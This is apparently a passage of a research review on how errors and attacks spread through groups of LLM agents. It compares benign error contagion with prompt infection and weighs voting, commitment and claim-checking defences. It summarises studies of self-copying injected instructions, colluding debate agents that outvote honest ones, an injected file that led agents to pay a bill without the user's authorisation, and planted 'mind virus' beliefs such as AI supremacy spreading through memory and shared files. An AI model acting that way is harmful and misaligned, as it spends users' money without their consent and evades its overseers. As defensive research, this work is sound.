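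These results are consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee against everything that faulty members might do. A group that tolerates six weak but honest members may still fail with six that lie about their answers and their confidence. The theorem also assumes that members cannot independently tell right values from wrong ones, whereas the probe gave them a way to do so.

### When one agent lies about its confidence

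Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the confidence rule in groups of four strong agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary that always reported a confidence of 1.0. They compared the rule with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent judges its peers' answers for itself.

In Self-Anchored Consensus, an agent uses its own model to score every answer, including its own, from 0 to 1. It discards up to *F* of its neighbours' lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. *F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the designer expects any agent to have. Lee and colleagues set it to 3 to cover the adversary and the two weaker agents.

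The table gives accuracy in per cent when every agent could read all the others. The common-sense test had 30 questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weaker one. The mathematics test had 100 questions, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Test and method | Strong agents, start → end | Weaker agents, start → end | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, reported confidence | 85 → 17 | 72 → 17 | 16.7 |
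| Common sense, Self-Anchored Consensus | 83 → 82 | 77 → 80 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics, reported confidence | 81 → 50 | 23 → 49 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics, Self-Anchored Consensus | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 | 80.0 |

Under the confidence rule, one liar among seven agents ruined the common-sense results, although the classical bound allows for two. The rule makes an agent adopt a more confident neighbour's answer whatever it thinks of the reasoning, so this result doesn't show that the liar persuaded GPT-5. A poorly designed rule can tolerate fewer faults than the bound permits.

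Self-Anchored Consensus mostly kept the strong agents from getting worse, but the group's answer was only about as accurate as a strong agent's first answer. It also takes more model calls than a vote without discussion. Each agent makes one call at the start and two more in every round, so seven agents need 49 calls for three rounds, compared with seven for the vote.

Lee and colleagues prove that the filter works if the network has enough connections. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Messages can then reach everyone even after each agent discards up to *F* neighbours. The answers an agent keeps score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent's own model assigns these scores, so the wrong answer passes the filter if that model gives the derivation of eight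 a high score.

Their definitions also show why conversion is hard to fit into such a proof. They count an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in any round, even if it follows the protocol, and they call honest agents that do this "temporary" Byzantine agents because discussion may correct them. By the same definition, an agent that starts out right also becomes Byzantine if discussion misleads it. *F* would have to include such agents, although nobody can know in advance which agents will be misled. Across the three kinds of network that Lee and colleagues tried, the strong agents' accuracy fell by at most 6 points, so conversion seems to have been fairly rare, but the proof assumes this without establishing it.

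### Designs that keep the count meaningful

A designer can keep conversion from affecting the vote by having agents commit to their answers before reading anyone else's. A coordinating program stores each agent's first answer and counts only those. In the example with seven agents, independent errors and a conversion chance of 0.3, this reduces the chance of three or more wrong votes from 34 to 2.6 per cent. If the agents have no coordinator they can trust, each can first publish a cryptographic digest of its answer, which acts like a sealed envelope, and reveal the answer only after all the digests are in.

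Committing also locks in each agent's claim. If everyone sees the same record, an agent can't give the answer 8 to one peer and 10 to another, so a simple majority vote is enough to tolerate *f* wrong answers among 2*f* + 1.

When agents commit their votes before discussion, the group loses the corrections that discussion can bring. In the debates by Becker and colleagues, discussion usually helped when at least two of the three agents were misinformed, so committed votes suit groups in which most agents start out right. Agents can still discuss the question after committing, and a coordinator could use their arguments to decide what to check. The coordinator could also send questions on which the first answers differ to a person or a stronger model.

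Committed answers don't prevent errors that the agents share from the start. To handle those, the designer has to count causes of error instead of agents. Suppose three of seven agents run on one model, two on a second and two on a third. A gap in the first model's knowledge can make three agents wrong at once, which exceeds *f* = 2. It is safer to give each model one vote, decided by a majority of its copies. The group then has three votes and can tolerate one bad model if a trusted program counts them. Under the full Byzantine bound, it would need four models to tolerate one bad one.

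The same applies to sources. If all seven agents read the same outdated price list, they have only one source, and the group can't tolerate a single fault in it, however many models it uses. Agents that seem separate may also share a search index, a summary or a stored note written by the same earlier agent. Even agents with different models and sources may make some of the same mistakes, because their training data overlap. With Patel and colleagues' figures of a 5 per cent error rate and a correlation of 0.08, two agents are wrong together on 0.63 per cent of steps, two and a half times as often as independent agents would be.

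An outside check can make the number of faulty agents much less important. For the party problem, a program can calculate each venue's cost from the original text. With eight guests, the venues cost 240 and 200 dollars, so eight is wrong because the costs should be equal. With ten, both cost 250 dollars. If the check is reliable, one agent with the right answer is enough, even if the other six agree on eight.

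The check has to start from the original problem. A program that only tested the wrong agent's equation would find that 200 does equal 25 × 8 and approve the answer. Likewise, the way to check a price list is to ask the venue, since other documents may have copied the list. A second language model may not be an outside check, because it can share the agents' error if it runs on the same model or reads the same false document. The verifier in Becker and colleagues' debates never raised accuracy. For questions with no quick outside check, such as whether most people would consider an action unethical, the designer has to rely on how many separate models and sources support an answer.

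## How benign contagion differs from prompt infection

A prompt infection gives agents an instruction to pass on, while benign contagion needs only a false claim that agents believe. This difference matters a good deal for stopping an error from spreading, even though the Byzantine bound is the same whether a faulty member lies or makes an honest mistake.

| | Benign error contagion | Prompt infection |
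|---|---|---|
| What travels | A claim that agents take to be true | An instruction that agents carry out |
| Whether the content demands its own copying | No, agents repeat it because their work depends on it | Yes |
| Who chooses the wording and the entry point | Nobody | The attacker |
| The first errors | Random, or shared by agents with the same model or source | Coordinated, if the attacker reaches several agents |
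| What stops the spread | Evidence against the claim, or enough agents that keep the right answer | Agents that ignore the instruction or fail to copy it |
| What a detector can look for | Claims that lack support or conflict with the evidence | Instructions inside documents and messages, repeated text, actions outside the task |

### Instructions that copy themselves

In an ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page, and a model that reads it carries it out. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) described an attack in which the instruction also makes the agent reproduce it, so the next agent reads it too. They tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in simulated pipelines, where the first agent read an outside document and later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on the first agent's output.

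To measure the effect of copying, Lee and Tiwari also ran the attack without it. When each agent saw only some of the earlier messages, the version without copying rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying version got further, although it succeeded about 20 per cent less often than when all agents read the full history. When GPT-4o agents read the full history, copying raised the success rate of scams, malware and manipulated content by only about 14 per cent, presumably because later agents could read the earlier messages anyway.

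A false claim contains no instruction to copy it, so it may disappear if no later step needs it. But it can survive a paraphrase, whereas a prompt infection depends on fairly exact copying. Some of the attacks failed because an agent reproduced only part of the instruction, which happened more often with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4o.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. That agent's instruction reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns, but only when it also manipulated the scores that decided which memories the agents recalled. Otherwise, it died out after about three turns. The false claims in Yu and colleagues' shared-memory experiment persisted without any such manipulation.

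Later work has extended these attacks to memory and files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Das and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give agents harmful goals. The agents could store these goals for later agents to pursue, including agents running on a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

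### The same kind of falsehood in different packaging

Xie and colleagues distinguish errors that arise at random from attacks in which someone chooses the wording and the entry point. To measure the effect of wording, they inserted false claims as ordinary messages in six frameworks. The tasks covered data analysis, general knowledge, and problems in logic and calculation. They stated some claims plainly and worded others to invoke either official authority or a made-up security emergency.

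Plain claims reached the final product in under 12 per cent of runs in every combination of framework and task except MetaGPT on logic and calculation, where the figure was 46.7 per cent. Packaged claims reached it in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five frameworks and in 32 to 52 per cent in the sixth, CrewAI.

The low rate for plain claims is a poor estimate of how often honest errors spread. Agents respond to the wording of a message, whatever the intent behind it, and an honest agent can also write with authority. It might, for example, misread a company policy and cite it in support of a wrong rule. The outdated notice had this kind of authority because it came in an agent's system instructions. Unlike a plain claim, an agent's own mistake may also come with a derivation, as in the party problem. The figures do show how much an attacker gains by choosing the wording.

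### Winning the vote without changing minds

An attacker who controls several agents can make a group give a wrong answer without persuading any of the others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MADBench*, using debates among five GPT-4o agents. After the agents had revised their responses once, a further model call, the orchestrator, read them and gave the group's answer. The researchers changed the instructions of up to three agents to make them argue for wrong answers. They counted an attack as successful if the group gave a wrong answer to a question that it answered correctly without the attack.

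When three agents colluded on the same wrong answer, the attack succeeded in 28.30 per cent of cases. Yet at most 3.26 per cent of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so the attack succeeded mostly because of the number of colluders.

One question was which film came first in an all-time box-office table. The right answer was *Avatar*, but the three colluders named *Avengers: Endgame*. Both honest agents began with *Avatar*. After reading the others' responses, they called the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous, and the orchestrator followed the majority. It isn't clear whether the 3.26 per cent includes cases like this, in which honest agents stop defending the right answer without adopting the wrong one.

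Researchers therefore need to measure outvoting and persuasion separately. If they record only the group's answer, they could mistake all of the harm for contagion, but they would miss most of it by recording only whether honest agents changed their answers.

The orchestrator limited the damage because it could compare the evidence behind the answers. Three identical wrong answers out of five would always win a simple majority vote, but the orchestrator usually avoided the wrong answer. This makes it a valuable target. When Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time.

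They also varied how the three compromised agents worked together. The success rate fell from 28.30 to 11.32 per cent when each agent chose a wrong answer separately, and to 5.66 per cent when each sent different answers to different peers. The Byzantine bound is so strict because agents may send conflicting messages, but here that behaviour did the least harm to accuracy.

Honest agents don't collude, and if their errors are scattered, their votes look like those of agents that chose separately. But copies of one model can make the same error, and in a vote, this looks the same as collusion.

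A rate of 28.30 per cent fits 15 questions out of 53, so the samples were small. A single compromised agent has nobody to collude with, so the "colluding" and "separate" conditions should give similar results, but the reported rates were 14.81 and 7.55 per cent. This difference may be noise or a side effect of the different instructions, which makes the larger gap with three agents less certain too.

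With newer models, three colluders succeeded much less often, in 6.90 per cent of cases with GPT-5 and 3.28 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Each debate used the same model in every role, so these rates alone don't show whether honest agents became harder to persuade, the orchestrator judged the evidence better, or the compromised agents argued less effectively.

### An attack that sets off an honest error

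The two kinds of spread can occur in the same run. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, the agents had to update an address using a file. An attacker had added an instruction to that file telling them to read a second file, an ordinary bill the attacker had not edited. When a single agent did the task, it read the bill but changed only the address.

In the debate, two of the five agents initially recommended paying the bill. One considered it unrelated, another thought it might matter, and the last recommended only the change of address. After one round, all five supported the payment, and the orchestrator sent 98.70 from the user's account.

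The attacker had asked only for the file to be read. The agents came up with the idea that the user also wanted the bill paid, and it spread because they read each other's reasons. A filter might have caught the original instruction, but the later messages about the payment were sincere.

Debate also made some attacks less effective. When the researchers put false documents in the collections that three of the five agents searched, the attack on accuracy succeeded 74 per cent as often as it did against a single agent. These documents also told agents to repeat the false result to their peers, so the test combined a false claim with a hostile instruction.

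### Ideas that spread without direction at every step

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a case between benign contagion and prompt infection. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. Like a prompt infection, a mind virus promotes its own spread. But agents pick it up through open conversation and often retell it in their own words, and nobody directs the later steps.

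In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one of them a belief and a drive to spread it, using starting prompts they had selected for spreading well. Some beliefs were mostly harmless, such as a deep concern for whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI systems over people. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the concern for whales and began writing code to translate whale calls.

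Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Frontier models tended to be more resistant, with some exceptions.

Much of this spread came directly from the first agent. When that agent could contact only one other, the belief usually failed to reach the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore built a second test, in which agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in the files an agent kept. If a carrier converts a new agent with probability *p* at each meeting, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each carrier meets more than 1/*p* agents. If *p* is 16 per cent, each carrier must meet at least seven agents.

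Some ideas lasted for ten steps, but their content often changed. One began as a claim that the agents' existence depended on American technology, but several steps later, agents were passing on a document about the stability of their Linux system. The transmission rate held up even as the original ideology faded. Versions that asked for word-for-word copying changed less, which also made them more like a prompt infection.

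A detector that searches for the original wording would miss an idea that has changed this much. But the agents can recognise that somebody is urging them to spread an idea, and a brief warning in the system prompt made them almost immune. A wrong price comes with no such urging, and Becker and colleagues' more general warning only partly protected their agents.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They wrote the beliefs, selected the prompts and chose the first agent, so their results don't show how often such beliefs would arise on their own.

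### What each defence can catch

Many defences against prompt infection help a model separate its user's instructions from other text. Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that sent it, which lowered the attack's success rate by only 5 per cent. Combining the label with a special mark on agents' text stopped every attack in the test, and combining it with a rule against changing the user's instructions cut the success rate to 3 per cent. Lee and Tiwari wrote these attacks by hand, and attacks generated by a program might still get through.

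Labels of this kind do little against unintentional errors. Debating agents can already distinguish their peers' text from other text, and they still adopt wrong answers. A filter for hostile instructions would pass the message that two venues cost the same at eight guests, because it contains no instruction. Lin and colleagues report that Karunanidhi (2026) similarly found that plain false assertions got past content screening. Giving less weight to untrusted sources could restore accuracy, but it could also exclude good evidence.

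Xie and colleagues compared their claim-checking layer with three other defences. The first had each agent review its own output, the second checked whole messages before other agents read them, and the third controlled which agent could act next. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with a usable result free of the false claim, averaged over three frameworks.

| Defence | Plain claim | Packaged claim |
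|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 83 | 6 |
| Check on whole messages | 31 | 1 |
| Control of who acts next | 46 | 2 |
| Check on single claims, fastest mode | 95 | 84 |
| Check on single claims, strictest mode | 95 | 91 |

Self-review did almost nothing against packaged claims. It looks effective against plain ones, but those seldom reached the final product even without any defence. The check on whole messages kept the false claim out of 79 per cent of runs, but only 11 per cent of runs produced a usable result, so it often kept the claim out by stopping the work.

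Checking single claims worked on both kinds because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who wrote it or how official it sounds. The method needs reliable evidence, which the researchers supplied in a knowledge base. It also doesn't work on everything that spreads. The bill in the payment case was genuine, so checking its contents would have found nothing wrong. Stopping the payment required checking whether the user had authorised it.

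Cleaning up after a false claim also takes the same work whether the claim was malicious or accidental, and it is easier if each stored note records its sources. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues (2026) of an agent that learned new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all.

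A designer can ignore intent when calculating a worst-case bound, but not when estimating how often a group of agents will fail. That estimate depends on how often errors occur, where they start and how convincing they are, and an attacker can change all three.

In the LangGraph results for the outdated notice, adoption was 100 per cent when the error began with the coordinator and 9.7 per cent when it began with one of the three workers. If an honest error were equally likely to begin with any of these four agents, average adoption would be (100 + 3 × 9.7)/4, or about 32 per cent. An attacker who could reach the coordinator would start there and get 100 per cent.

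Attackers can also try again. At the 3.28 per cent success rate measured for GPT-6 Astra, ten independent attempts would have about a 28 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9672¹⁰). A designer can estimate the risk from honest errors by running the system on ordinary tasks and counting failures, but that count won't capture the risk from an attacker who looks for the system's weakest point and keeps trying.
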